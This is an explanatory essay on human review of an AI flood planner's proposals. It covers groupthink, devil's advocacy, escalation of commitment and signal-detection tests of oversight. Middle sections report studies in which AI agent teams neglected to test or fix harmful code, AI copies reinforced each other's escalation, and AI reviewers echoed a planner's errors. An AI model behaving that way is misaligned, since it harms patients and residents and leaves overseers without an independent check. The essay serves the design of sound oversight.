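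No participant's home or survival was at stake, and no AI advised the groups. The experiments also did not test members who had different amounts to lose, such as engineers from another river basin. The panel's membership may matter more than its size. Kertzer (2022) argues from 2,881 deliberations between US presidents and their advisers that the advisers' attitudes to using military force shaped what the country did.

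Groups may also do better on problems that have a correct answer than on those where they are seeking a consensus opinion. Jarrett (2009), in *How to improve group decision making*, summarises an analysis of 72 studies with 4,795 groups that found this difference. The flood panel could therefore spend its discussion on questions it can check, such as how long the crews need to open the dike, and leave "Is this worth it?" until last.

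### Janis's account of groupthink

The Yale psychologist Irving Janis proposed the best-known explanation of why capable people make bad decisions together. In what he called groupthink, members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically.

*Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) sets out Janis's theory in three stages. Groupthink starts with a cohesive group, which Janis thought necessary but not sufficient. The danger grows if the group is isolated, has members with similar backgrounds, lacks a methodical procedure or has a leader who pushes a favourite option. Stress increases the danger further, especially when members face an outside threat and see little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's.

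Members then develop symptoms such as feeling invulnerable, explaining away warnings, taking their own morality for granted and stereotyping their opponents. They also press dissenters to conform and keep their own doubts quiet, so everyone seems to agree. Some members shield the rest from bad news. In the last stage, the group considers few options, ignores the risks of the one it prefers, makes little use of experts and prepares no fallback plan.

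A water board whose members all live behind the dike would meet several of the starting conditions. Janis also thought that groupthink grows stronger when a policy is harsh. Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink* quotes him suggesting that members who face a moral dilemma depend more on the group to keep seeing themselves as decent people, which gives them more reason to keep it united. If he was right, a board would find it hardest to disagree about harsh proposals, where disagreement is most needed.

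### Problems with the evidence for groupthink

Janis developed the theory from American policy failures, including the poor defence of Pearl Harbor, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. Because he knew how each case had ended, he could easily find symptoms in the failures. Documents and memoirs that appeared later suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson worried more about political losses in Cuba and Vietnam than about keeping their advisers united.

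The missile crisis is also hard to classify as a simple success. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of groupthink research, describes Clark McCauley's argument that Kennedy's group made two decisions. The group quickly agreed on a tough military response, which McCauley considered groupthink, and only then carefully compared the forms it could take.

In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues analysed ten historical cases and linked groupthink to faulty organisation and procedures, but not to cohesion or a threatening situation. An analysis of nine laboratory studies also found no overall link between cohesion and decision quality, although cohesion based on liking one another might do harm in large groups. Cohesion based on commitment to the task did not show that pattern, which is mildly reassuring about mission commitment.

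Tests of groupthink theory as a whole have found little support for it. Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions in a role-playing experiment published in 2000. Aldag reports that the results supported two, significantly contradicted seven and showed no significant effect for the rest. He considers groupthink a good story with almost no evidence behind it, though he accepts that some of Janis's advice may be useful to groups under severe stress.

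Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, asked 108 employees in 30 company teams about a recent crisis. Three symptoms of groupthink, including pressure on dissenters, were associated with worse decision procedures. Three others, including a belief in the group's morality, were associated with better reported results (a correlation of 0.47), but the questions about the second three symptoms did not measure one consistent thing. The teams also rated their own performance, and a team that remembers a crisis as a success may also remember itself as united and moral.

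Janis's warnings about directive leaders and the lack of a methodical procedure have better support. In several experiments that Esser reviews, groups with directive leaders mentioned fewer facts or considered fewer solutions. When such leaders stated their preference early, groups tended to accept it, even though members privately agreed with it less. So the chair of the flood panel should speak last. A planner that opens the meeting with a recommendation might have a similar effect, but nobody seems to have tested this. There is also some evidence that close groups make poorer decisions when they have no methodical procedure.

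There is little laboratory evidence on how threat affects group decisions. Marlene Turner and colleagues told some groups that a video of their discussion would be shown in training classes if they performed badly. Close-knit groups that faced this threat made poor decisions, but so did loosely connected groups that didn't face it. In another of their experiments, threatened groups made better decisions when they had an excuse for possible failure.

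Accountability may help too. In a 1991 experiment by Marceline Kroon and colleagues, groups that expected to answer for their decision found it harder to agree, but they shared influence more evenly and made better and less risky decisions. A second study found similar effects on discussion among men but not among women. By promising to judge the panel on its evidence, the city might hold members accountable without blaming them for bad luck.

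### Decision quality in international crises

Bad decision procedures seem to matter whether or not groupthink causes them. In *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) examined 19 crises that US presidents faced after the Second World War. They scored each decision for seven defects, such as considering too few alternatives, searching poorly for information and failing to plan for setbacks. Outside experts rated how each crisis affected American interests and international conflict. Decisions with more defects tended to have worse results on both measures.

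The defects may not have caused the bad results. A crisis with no good options can both disrupt a president's deliberations and end badly, and historians may describe a process more harshly when they know it led to failure. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, also objected that the study relied on incomplete sources, citing new evidence that had changed the account of the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 cases. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) defended their study in the same issue of the journal, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

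*The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002) reached a similar result with different cases. Schafer and Crichlow coded 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993 and asked 21 foreign policy experts to rate the outcomes. Group structure and information handling were both related to the outcomes, while situational features mattered very little. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), an earlier analysis of the original 19 crises, had linked poor information handling to conditions that included biased leadership, a lack of methodical procedures and an inflated opinion of the group.

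These findings are encouraging for the flood panel because a city can change its procedures even though it can't control the river. However, they come from governments with human advisers, and few of the crises threatened the country's survival. Good procedures also improve the odds of success without guaranteeing it. Tetlock and colleagues found that the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 had followed careful deliberation.

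### Ways to protect dissent

The simplest protection is for members to write down their judgments before they talk. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time when they answered aloud, but far less often when they wrote their answers privately. The task had no stakes and a clear answer, so the experiments show that private writing weakens social pressure, but they don't show that it improves decisions about floods.

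Written judgments also show the panel where it disagrees. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite an experiment in which teams decided better when members had preferred different options before the discussion. Groups otherwise spend most of their time on information everyone already has, according to an analysis Jarrett summarises. If five members put the chance of a dike failure near 80% and the two engineers put it near 20%, the panel knows at once what to discuss.

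Members of the flood panel already spend ten minutes alone listing measures before they open the planner's proposal. They could add their estimate of the risk and their preferred option to the same sheet, then write both again after reading the proposal. If all seven estimates then move to 90%, that counts as only one new piece of evidence, because all seven members read the same proposal.

A second method is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the favoured option. In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found, according to De Dreu and Weingart, that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* describes the usual comparison as an approach based on expert advice without any conflict, which resembles a panel that hears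 only from its planner. But much of this research gave students business or forecasting problems, and their mistakes had few consequences for them.

Sincere dissent seems to work better than assigned dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which people heard identical arguments from a sincere dissenter or an appointed one and then listed their thoughts. Those who heard the appointed dissenter mostly thought of more reasons for their original view. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues measured the number and quality of solutions people produced. People did better with a sincere dissenter than with any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one they knew believed the assigned position.

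The two sets of findings are compatible because Schwenk compared an appointed critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared an appointed critic with a sincere dissenter. The Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* suggests that sincerity matters because people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. It adds that even a mistaken dissenter can free others to speak. Nemeth's experiments, though, did not require that more and better ideas lead to a correct decision.

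A city can appoint members who will probably disagree sincerely, such as the district's residents, but it cannot order anyone to do so. If the written judgments are still unanimous, the panel should appoint a critic, and choose a different one each time. In Yale Alumni Magazine, the management scholar Jeffrey Sonnenfeld warns that colleagues soon discount a permanent critic as someone reading from a script. The critic should oppose whichever option is ahead, so if the panel is about to refuse, the critic should argue that the refusal will drown people in the city.

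The fourth method is the pre-mortem, popularized by Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied fire commanders. Members imagine that their decision has already failed and write down why. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, students assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence in it more than other kinds of criticism did. Lower confidence helps only if the students had been overconfident, and the experiment did not measure whether their judgments became more accurate.

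The flood panel should therefore imagine two failures. In one, crews opened the dike and 1,500 people in the district died because the only road out was already under water. In the other, the panel refused, and the dike gave way an hour before the engineer expected. If the panel spends five minutes on each, it might find a fact that someone can still check by phone. A panel that imagined only the first failure would be more likely to refuse, regardless of the evidence.

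Of the four methods, private writing takes the least effort and is the hardest to do badly, so the panel should use it every time. None of the four removes a fear that all seven members share, so even unanimous private judgments may just reflect that fear.

### AI systems as extra reviewers

A city protected by a dike could add dozens of AI reviewers at little cost, and unlike residents, these reviewers would not face the danger of a flood. But a team of AI systems can be less careful than one system working alone.

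Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would already cost an average of $1,445 a patient.

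Each team had a manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent, so teams missed about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result from one agent, or from a team on one task, is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave on another task.

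Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it when they did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. However, another AI labelled the behaviours from the transcripts, and this kind of statistical analysis cannot prove that they caused the gap. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap less clearly.

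People do something similar. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Before it ended, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener had gone for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

The researchers then tried to make the teams safer. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible did not reliably close it either. The table shows how much the more successful changes raised the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged across the models.

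| Change to the team | Gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) |
| Written safety document | 15 |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 32 |
| *A single agent instead of a team* | *24* |

The safety lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. Having a safety lead alone worked unevenly for two of the five models, and combining the role with a document was the most reliable approach. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead also helped with the one model whose full results appear in the study's main text. All the models came from Anthropic, and the agents were building things rather than judging another system's proposal.

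A human panel could still use the idea as a precaution that takes little effort. One of the outside engineers could be responsible for whether all the parts of the plan work together, from the river gauge to the road closures, and could send any part back for checking. The city has to define the job carefully. In the sepsis task, safety meant treating more patients. An engineer told to protect only the city would lean towards flooding, while one told to prevent harm from the panel's own actions would lean towards refusal. The engineer should work from the panel's written objective, which covers both the city and the district.

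Even with correct river readings, a second AI model can repeat the first one's mistakes. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and some use one model's output to train another. A reviewer that sees the planner's reasoning may also simply accept it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that in one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A city that buys the two best models may therefore get a less independent second opinion than it expects.

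The city can estimate how much the models' errors overlap from past floods. Suppose the planner and a second model each misjudge 20 of 100 high waters. If their errors were independent, they would both misjudge 4 of the same high waters, so the second model would catch 16 of the planner's mistakes. If they both misjudge the same 15, it catches only 5.

For this reason, AI reviewers should not have votes. Suppose the city added two AI reviewers to the seven-member panel, and both always repeated the planner's recommendation. A majority of nine is five, so an unjustified proposal to flood the district would need only three human votes. If each human member wrongly approved 30% of the time, the panel's rate of wrongful approval would rise from 12.6% to 35%, which is worse than if one member decided alone. The AI reviewers can instead send the panel written objections, each with a fact that a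 person can check.

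## Reviewing a request to go further

Suppose the panel approves the flooding at a 71% risk and crews open the dike. As the planner predicted, 150 people in the district die. The river falls, but less than the planner expected, and by evening the chance that the dike fails is 15% instead of the 7% on the approval form. The planner now proposes flooding a second district. It estimates that this would kill 240 people and cut the risk from 15% to 6%.

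This time the panel has an earlier decision to defend. A member may say that if the dike fails after all, 150 people will have died for nothing. That thought treats past losses as a reason to continue, which can lead to escalation of commitment. Economists call losses that can't be recovered sunk costs, and they usually advise ignoring them.

### What a second flooding would achieve

Cutting the risk by nine percentage points would save an average of 180 of the 2,000 lives at stake but cause 240 deaths. The table includes evacuation and sandbags, with the same assumptions as before, in case the city has not used them yet.

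| Choice | Deaths from the measure | Risk of dike failure | Deaths from dike failure | Total expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing more | 0 | 15% | 300 | 300 |
| Flood the second district | 240 | 6% | 120 | 360 |
| Evacuate and sandbag | 20 | 4.5% | 90 | 110 |

The panel should refuse the second flooding and evacuate. Adding the 150 earlier deaths to every row would raise all three totals equally, so their order would not change. If the second flooding removes 60% of the risk at any level, it is better than doing nothing only when the risk is above 20%.

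The first 150 people did not die for nothing, whatever the panel decides next. Flooding their district cut the risk from 71% to 15%, which prevented 1,120 expected deaths. A second flooding would not make the first one any more useful.

Some philosophers think sunk costs can matter. Thomas Kelly argued in 2004 that people may reasonably care whether past sacrifices came to nothing, and may act to redeem them. That could be a good reason for someone to accept a loss herself, but it is a much weaker reason to kill people in another district, who had no part in the first decision. To prefer the second flooding to doing nothing, the panel would have to value redeeming the earlier deaths as highly as saving 60 lives.

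Even so, the argument probably does sway people. In 1996 the psychologist Hal Arkes reported that people sometimes choose against their own interests to avoid waste, and *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a later replication, reproduced two of his three studies. Ethan Meyers and colleagues reported in 2019 that people were more willing to continue a harmful and futile action, and found it more acceptable, when someone had already sacrificed something for it. Their participants judged imaginary cases that involved no AI and no threat to themselves.

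The first flooding's results are still evidence about the second. According to the approval form, the first would remove 90% of the risk, but it removed only 79%. If the second falls short by the same proportion, it will save about 158 lives instead of 180. The panel should ask the planner what went wrong, because a model that overestimated the effect of one flooding may overestimate the effect of the next.

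### Staw's experiment

Barry Staw, who later helped propose the threat-rigidity thesis, was thinking about the Vietnam War when he wrote *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976). American leaders had kept adding troops as the losses grew, and Staw adapted his title from a protest song about soldiers whose captain orders them deeper into a river. His experiment was about business, and nobody in it faced any danger.

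He asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Half chose one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, to receive $10 million for research. The other half read that a predecessor had made that choice. All then saw results for the next five years, in which the chosen division had done either better or worse than the other. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The table shows the average amount they gave to the division that had received the first $10 million.

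| Who made the first decision | Chosen division did well | Chosen division did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| A predecessor | $8.35 million | $9.43 million |

Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it far more money than the other students did. Those who had made the first choice themselves gave $3.64 million more than those who hadn't when results were bad, but only $0.83 million more when results were good. Staw concluded that people put more into a failure when they feel responsible for it.

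The experiment cannot show that $13.07 million was too much, because nobody knows what the right amount would have been. A struggling division might need the money more, and even students with no responsibility for the first decision gave slightly more after bad results than after good ones. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) explains that researchers therefore compare people who made the first decision with people who did not, and treat the difference as escalation. The flood example is easier to judge because the panel has estimates of how many people each choice would kill.

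### Why people might go further

Staw's own explanation was self-justification. Abandoning a plan means admitting it was a mistake, and continuing puts off that admission. In three experiments, Schultze and colleagues looked for signs of this in how people handle evidence. People responsible for a failing investment searched for information as fairly as others did, but they gave more credit to whatever favoured reinvesting, which partly explained why they reinvested more. A flood panel could therefore collect reports for and against a second flooding and still misjudge them. An engineer who had no part in the first vote could rate the reliability of each report before the panel discusses it.

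A second explanation is that people who see the money they have spent as a loss will gamble to win it back, as prospect theory predicts. This fits investors better than the flood panel, since no gamble can bring back the 150 dead. It might still apply to a member who hopes to win back the panel's reputation.

People may also be more willing to continue a project when it is nearly finished. In a 1985 study by Arkes and Catherine Blumer, 85% of participants would spend the last $1 million of a $10 million budget on a new aeroplane after a competitor had launched a better one. Only 17% would spend $1 million on the same aeroplane if the company had not yet spent anything. But the first group's project was also 90% finished. When Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied progress and past spending separately in 1993, only progress affected people's choices. Finishing can be sensible, because spending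 the last tenth of the budget may deliver a complete product. A second district does not complete the first, so the panel should be wary of words such as "finish the job".

People may also stick with a plan to protect their reputation, and observers do tend to trust those who persist. A member who cares about their reputation might vote for a second flooding without believing in it.

People who choose a plan usually liked it better to begin with, and they may continue for that reason alone, which would call this whole line of research into question. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) found that people who preferred the chosen option reinvested about as much whether or not they had chosen it themselves. After controlling for preference, it found no further effect of responsibility. If this is right, replacing the panel will help only if the new members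 had not favoured the first flooding.

### How well the finding has held up

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined earlier research on what causes escalation. Preference for the original decision had a small effect, which the researchers judged too small to explain the effect of responsibility. They also compared studies in which participants really made the first decision with studies that merely assigned it to them, and found no difference in escalation. This is a problem for Staw's account as well, because people should have more to justify when the decision was really theirs. The average effect across published studies can be too high if researchers didn't publish experiments that found no effect.

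*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021), the closest repetition of Staw's experiment, found that who had made the first decision had no measurable effect on how much money people gave a division, even after bad results. People gave more to divisions that had done well. In the study, 425 people completed Polish translations of Staw's materials, and the analysis covered 365 of them, after excluding those who had answered very quickly or very slowly. That sample was about one and a half times the size of Staw's. Only about one person in nine split the money equally, so boredom probably does not explain the result.

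However, Białek and colleagues did not ask participants who made the first decision to write a short justification of it, as Staw had, so those participants may have felt less responsible. This omission cannot explain every failure to find escalation, because Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, also found none when they used Staw's design for people responsible for a failing choice. Białek and colleagues list other mixed results, including one study in which German participants escalated and Chinese participants did not.

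Some experiments with real money have given Staw more support. In *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023), participants played a card game based on poker and could win a few euros. At each stage they either paid to see another card or gave up. They were more likely to keep paying when they had made the earlier bets themselves than when a computer had made them. This remained true in two further experiments that controlled for preference, which contradicts the 2009 result. Describing the outcomes as losses also made people continue more often.

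Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, studied Staw's question in an economics laboratory. People reacted differently to bad news about an investment when they had chosen it themselves and the news came with a financial loss. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment*, repeated part of Staw's work to see whether changing the decision-maker reduces escalation, with mixed results. In the first of their two experiments, they found no evidence that the effect was stable over time. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reported partial support for Staw. This replication was preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plan before collecting data, so they could not choose the analysis that looked best.

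The effect now looks real in some conditions but less reliable than its reputation suggests, and it may depend on how researchers test for it. Białek and colleagues cite a study in which the same people gave weight to sunk costs in imaginary scenarios but did the reverse in a behavioural task. Nobody has tested the effect on a panel that has just approved deaths and been through a disaster. Members' wish to justify themselves could be far stronger there, or horror at the first result could make them refuse anything similar. A city should take simple precautions, but it has no good reason to assume that a panel that approved one flooding will approve the next.

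### Escalation in an AI model

The planner also recommended the first flooding. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, used a version of Staw's investment task to test whether OpenAI's language model o4-mini escalates. Working alone, the model did the opposite of Staw's students. It gave the division it had chosen $14.41 million of the $20 million after good results, but only $4.65 million after bad ones. When a predecessor had chosen the failing division, it gave slightly more, $5.18 million.

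In another study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment before deciding. They escalated in 46.2% of 249 runs when one copy was in charge and the other only advised, and in 99.2% of 251 runs when the two were equals. Barkett and colleagues take this as a warning that AI systems may reinforce each other's mistakes instead of correcting them.

The 99.2% escalation rate needs checking before anyone relies on it. The paper reports that the average share of money that went to consumer products was 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, identical to the two escalation rates. It gives the overall average as 0.487, but two groups of nearly equal size with those averages would produce about 0.73. At least one of these figures must be wrong. The paper's discussion also describes the model's decisions in this study as rational, which does not fit near-universal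 escalation.

The last study gave the model a personal stake. In 2,000 runs, it played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over two decades. The executive owned stock options tied to that division, feared losing his job, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. On average the model put 68.95% of a $50 million budget into the division, and in 97.45% of runs it put in at least 60%.

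In this study, Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split but did not run the same task without the personal story, so it is unclear how much the story changed the result. The model gave less than a quarter of the money to the failing division in the first study, which suggests the story had a large effect, but that task used different figures and a different budget. The stock options also gave the executive a selfish reason to favour the division. The paper covers only one model, from April 2025, which is a poor guide to what a newer planner would do.

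A city can run the missing comparison on its own planner. In new sessions, the technician asks whether to flood the second district, using two different prompts. In one, the technician tells the planner that the panel flooded the first district on its advice and that 150 people died. In the other, the technician mentions only that the first district is under water. Both prompts include the same river readings and how far the level fell after the dike was opened, because those are evidence. If the planner recommends the second flooding much more often with the first prompt, its recommendation depends partly on sunk costs. The city should also keep personal stories out of the planner's instructions, such as that it has protected the city for twenty years, because it doesn't need them to forecast a flood.

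### New reviewers for each stage

Staw and Jerry Ross recommended that the people who make the first decision not make the later ones. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tried this with 123 employees of an international engineering firm, all with some managerial experience. The employees responded to a written scenario that the firm's managers had helped make realistic.

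In the scenario, the firm had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million sale and had spent $60,000 of it, but the customer now seemed likely to choose a competitor. Employees could stop, or risk the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of recovering everything. Continuing would lose $80,000 on average, while stopping would lose $60,000. Some read that they had authorised the spending, and others that a predecessor had. The scenario also described the original decision as either good or poor judgment. The table shows how many chose to continue.

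| Who authorised the spending | Good judgment | Poor judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The employee | 21 of 31 (68%) | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| A predecessor | 11 of 28 (39%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Overall, 30 of 60 employees continued with their own decision and 26 of 58 continued with a predecessor's, a small difference. New decision-makers were less likely than the original ones to continue, but only when the scenario had praised the original judgment. When it had criticised that judgment, the people who had made the original decision were the most willing to stop. Dunegan and colleagues concluded that a firm might do better to keep the original managers and be frank about the failure.

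That advice goes further than the evidence. The version with praise also described the choice in terms of money saved or earned, while the version with criticism described it in terms of losses, so either difference might have affected the result. The employees also imagined making the first decision rather than actually making it. Still, the result gives the chair of the flood panel a reason to wait until after the vote at the second meeting before telling members that they were right the first time, though they may well have been.

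New reviewers can also inherit a commitment. Brian Gunia, Niro Sivanathan and Adam Galinsky reported in *Vicarious Entrapment* that people put more money into someone else's failing plan when they felt a connection to that person. Białek and colleagues describe related research in which people kept eating a bland cake because someone else had invested time and money in it. A colleague from the same water board, or any newcomer who has seen the flooded district, might feel a similar loyalty.

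For these reasons, the four board members who do not sit on the panel are weak substitutes. They know the original members well, and they may have advised in favour of the first flooding. The city could instead call in the two substitute engineers from other river basins and give the district seats to residents of the second district. That would make four new votes out of seven, enough to block the proposal if all four vote against it. The three original board members would stay and could explain what happened during the first flooding.

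This arrangement makes the panel more likely to refuse, since residents will rarely vote to flood their own homes. In the card game, too, people who had not made the earlier bets were more likely to give up too soon. This bias is acceptable while evacuation is available and safer. If the city has no such option and the risk is clearly above 20%, the panel should be careful not to assume that newcomers have better judgment because they are detached. The handover also takes perhaps fifteen minutes if the substitutes have followed events by radio.

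### Stopping rules

A stopping rule states in advance what result will end a course of action. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of reducing escalation. One that worked was to set a minimum target and agree to change the plan if the results fell short. The flood panel could write its rule before crews open the first dike, when there are no results yet for members to explain away.

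The wording of such a rule matters a great deal, because a limit on total deaths is another way of letting sunk costs decide. In 1995 the psychologist Chip Heath reported that people often set themselves a budget and stop when it runs out, even when spending more would pay off. Suppose the panel resolved never to cause more than 200 deaths in total. After the first 150, that rule would permit another flooding that killed 40 people and saved nobody, but forbid one that killed 100 and saved 500.

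The rule should therefore compare future deaths with future benefits. Given the figures for the second district, the panel could agree to flood it only if evacuation is impossible and inspectors estimate the risk at above 20%. If the city can evacuate and sandbag, a second flooding reduces deaths only if the risk is above about 67%, because the other measures have already removed most of the danger. The panel should recalculate the threshold for every district, since each has a different number of residents.

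Members can still argue that the situation has changed, and sometimes they will be right. A rule without exceptions could force the panel to refuse wrongly, for example if the river suddenly started undermining a hospital wall. But if a simple majority can suspend the rule, the panel may do so that same evening. As a compromise, the panel could require five votes to set the rule aside and a written statement of the new fact that justifies doing so, not just the argument that "we have come too far to stop."

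### Judging the process

Simonson and Staw also reported less escalation when people expected others to judge how they made a decision instead of how it turned out. This approach, known as process accountability, has become standard advice. It might work because people judged on the outcome can hope that one more investment will rescue it, and that hope is no help to people judged on their process.

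The evidence has since weakened. In *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and did not find the original effects. A second experiment made people more strongly accountable, but the replication as a whole failed.

Another of Simonson and Staw's remedies was to make a bad outcome less threatening to the person responsible. This conflicts with the engineering firm's results, where people who read that their judgment had been good were the most likely to continue. Reassurance may relieve someone of the need to prove they were right, or it may persuade them that the plan is still sound. Until researchers know when each happens, a city should not count on reassurance to prevent a second flooding.

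The city should still promise to judge its panel on the evidence, so that members aren't tempted to gamble to keep their seats. But the promise probably won't do much about a member who sincerely believes that a second flooding is needed to justify the first. A new voter and a written threshold are better safeguards in that case.

### When going further is right

Research on escalation can make persistence look like a mistake by definition. But many good plans go badly at first, and abandoning them too soon also causes harm. Barkett and colleagues include the Sydney Opera House among projects researchers have used to study escalation. It opened ten years late and cost about fourteen times the original estimate, but few people in Sydney now wish the builders had stopped. Neither the overruns nor the building's later success is enough to tell whether continuing was justified at the time.

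In the flood example, suppose crews find that fallen trees have blocked half of the opening in the first dike. That would explain why the river fell less than the planner predicted, and the crews can fix it. Clearing the trees would kill an expected 5 crew members but cut the risk of failure from 15% to 9%. Total expected deaths would then be 185, compared with 300 if the panel does nothing. If the city also evacuates and uses sandbags, clearing the trees lowers expected deaths from 110 to 79.

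Clearing the trees is a further commitment to the first flooding, but the reason for it is its future effects. The first district is already under water, so sending more water through it adds little harm, while a second district still has people and homes to lose. Earlier losses can't be undone, but the situation they produced can make the next step less harmful. A panel that refused to take any further step with the first flooding, for fear of escalating, would fail to save about 31 people.

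Almost anyone with a failing plan can blame a temporary setback. The panel should ask what will happen, and when, if the planner's explanation is right. If trees are the problem, the river at the painted marker should start to fall soon after crews clear them. The outside engineer can estimate how far it will fall, and she should write down that figure before the work begins. If the river does not fall, the explanation was probably wrong, and the panel should be more skeptical of the planner's next proposal.

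## Testing the review process

An auditor with a checklist could confirm that the city now has a panel, a form and a set of checks, but nobody has used any of them in a real flood. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts such checklists with tests of whether oversight works, and warns that a checklist alone may do little to reduce risk. Practical tests need people who know how to run experiments. For the flood panel, a practical test means giving it proposals for which someone already knows the right answer.

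### Why an approval rate proves nothing

Suppose two cities' panels each receive 100 proposals, of which 90 are justified.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Approves, of 90 justified proposals | 90 | 80 |
| Approves, of 10 unjustified proposals | 0 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 90% | 90% |

Panel A made no mistakes, while Panel B made 20 and stopped none of the unjustified proposals. Someone who saw only the approval rate could not tell the two panels apart, and a low rate would not show how well a panel had judged the proposals either.

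Testing a panel only with unjustified proposals does not solve this, because a panel that refused everything would get full marks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same point about tests of how well people check AI-assisted work: scoring only the errors they catch rewards suspicion. It recommends mixing in surprising but true statements and counting any "correction" of them as a mistake. The flood panel also needs drills in which flooding the district is the right decision.

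Two measures from signal detection theory separate skill from suspicion. If *H* is the share of unjustified proposals that the panel refuses and *F* is the share of justified ones that it refuses, then

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)].

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means the panel is better at telling the two kinds of proposal apart. A negative *c* means the panel leans towards refusal. The table shows an invented panel before and after two kinds of training.

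| | Refuses unjustified | Refuses justified | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| After a lecture on the dangers of AI | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| After practice in checking evidence | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |

The lecture made the panel more suspicious but no better at judging proposals. If a refusal leads to evacuation and sandbags, a wrongful approval causes 122 deaths and a wrongful refusal causes 230. For 100 proposals that should be approved and 100 that should be refused, the panel's mistakes would cause 5,960 deaths before the lecture and 8,120 after it. Practice in checking evidence would reduce the number of deaths to 3,520.

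*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows the same effect in a mathematical model of people checking work without their usual automated tool. When the false-alarm rate they accept rises from 5% to 20%, the share of errors they catch rises from 21.5% to 50.6%, although their skill has not changed.

### Threats planted in airport baggage

Airports have used planted test cases for years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners press a button when they see a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was planted. They know that the system tests them, but they don't know when a planted image will appear.

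In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more planted images also found more real items, so the scores are useful. However, the planted images were easier to detect. Screeners found only 79% of the items in covert tests, and Buser and colleagues warn that someone who detects 90% of planted threats would not necessarily detect 90% of real ones.

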